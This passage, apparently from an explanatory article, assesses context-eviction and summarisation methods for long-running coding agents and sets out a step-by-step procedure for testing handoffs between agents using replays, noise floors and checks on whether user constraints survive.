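- Within an episode of exploration, the software removes the reasoning first, then search results and listings, then file contents and command output, and finally the rest.

The user's messages always stay, so the ban on `settings.yaml` would survive in the engineer's own words. The suspicion about the temporary file exists only in the reasoning, so it would survive only if the agent included it in the short description that it writes at the end of each exploration. That description is a small summary, so the method still relies on the agent's judgement about what will matter. The result of the one-worker run could also be lost, because the software removes the run early if the agent labels it as an action, even though a test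 result may not leave any trace in the files.

Semenov and Dorofeev claim that this lets an agent "operate indefinitely without coherence loss". Their main evidence is a single session in which GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, processing 80 million tokens with a limit of 80,000 at any one time. Over five such sessions, it solved 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. On three smaller benchmarks, the scores were equal or differed by about 3 points in either direction.

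Those tasks are independent of one another, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent that had forgotten every earlier task should score just as well, because the fresh sessions measure performance without any memory of those tasks. The result is good evidence that leftovers from old work did no harm, but it doesn't show whether the agent retained what it needed.

The researchers tested the claim about coherence on sequences of related tasks in three real projects, with one run per method. On two projects, agents completed every task with either structured eviction or ordinary compaction. On the third, the Linux kernel, the agent with structured eviction could still read the code details from the first task when it began the second, while the agent with a summary had to look them up again. In the fourth task, the agent with structured eviction got stuck in a loop and needed a person's help.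 With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, agents went back to code they had already examined, and tasks took up to twice as long. Structured eviction may well preserve more than a summary, and it cost 23% less in the related tasks, but the claim about coherence goes well beyond this evidence.

Saving removed text outside the context would make such losses recoverable. In an experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent that could retrieve dropped passages recalled about 95% of 12 facts, no matter how often it compacted its context. An agent that relied on successive summaries recalled 33% to 56%. The agents were asked for the facts directly, though, which rarely happens in real work.

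### Testing a planned handoff

An operator can test a handoff on stored work before relying on it. The procedure below combines the paired replays by Min, Wu and colleagues with the controls from the coding studies.

1. Choose interruption points at random from real runs, and include some that follow a failed test. Save the files, the state of any connected apps and the complete record at each point.
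2. Run the predecessor several times from each point with its full record. The differences between these runs are the noise floor.
3. Run the successor from the same state with each record under consideration, such as the transcript, a summary or a structured note. Write a new summary for each run, because summaries vary too.
4. Compare the next few actions with the predecessor's, treating commands that do the same thing as one action.
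5. List the user's constraints and count how many are still in each record. Then create situations in which the successor could break them.
6. Run the successor with only the original request and the current files, and again from a clean start without the predecessor's edits.
7. Let some of the runs finish, and record success and cost separately from agreement with the predecessor.

The noise floor in step 2 can be large. In the invented example, two samples of 24 actions from the same original history would differ by about 0.11 in total variation on average. Small samples also make the Kullback-Leibler divergence harder to use than total variation, which is always finite. An action with a probability of 5% is missing from 29% of samples of 24, and if it appears in the other sample, the divergence can be infinite.

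A few runs aren't enough to tell whether a particular handoff is harmful. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the three to five replays of each compaction into two halves, the harm measured in one half correlated at only 0.40 with the harm measured in the other. Averages over many interruption points are more reliable. Comparing single tokens instead of actions can mislead in another way. As *TurnOPD* (2026) points out, two models may agree on the next token simply because the text before it leaves little choice, as when they copy a file name.

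If the successor is a different model, some of the difference in behavior comes from the change of model rather than the record. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compares agents by their next actions after the same external history. An operator can do the same by giving both models the full transcript, and any difference in their next actions is the effect of changing models. Any further change when the successor gets a summary instead comes from the summary.

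Step 5 also checks behaviour because a rule can be in the record and still have no effect. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues had three models act on the same summaries, only 12.8% to 27.6% of the constraints' effect survived. All three models nearly always obeyed a constraint restated after the summary, so the operator can restate each rule to find out whether the record is at fault or the successor can't follow the rule at all.

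The clean start matters because a successor can agree closely with its predecessor and still do worse than if it had redone the work, as Opus did when it took over from Haiku. A distortion of zero means only that the successor acts as the predecessor would have, including making the same mistakes.

Min, Wu and colleagues therefore treat the model's behaviour with the full history as a baseline rather than as the best possible behaviour. In one of their tests, Kimi-K2.7-Code solved 84.5% of tasks with summaries written under the improved instructions and 82.7% with the full history. The difference is small, about six runs out of 336, but an operator who measured only fidelity to the full-history behaviour would have counted every departure from it as a loss.
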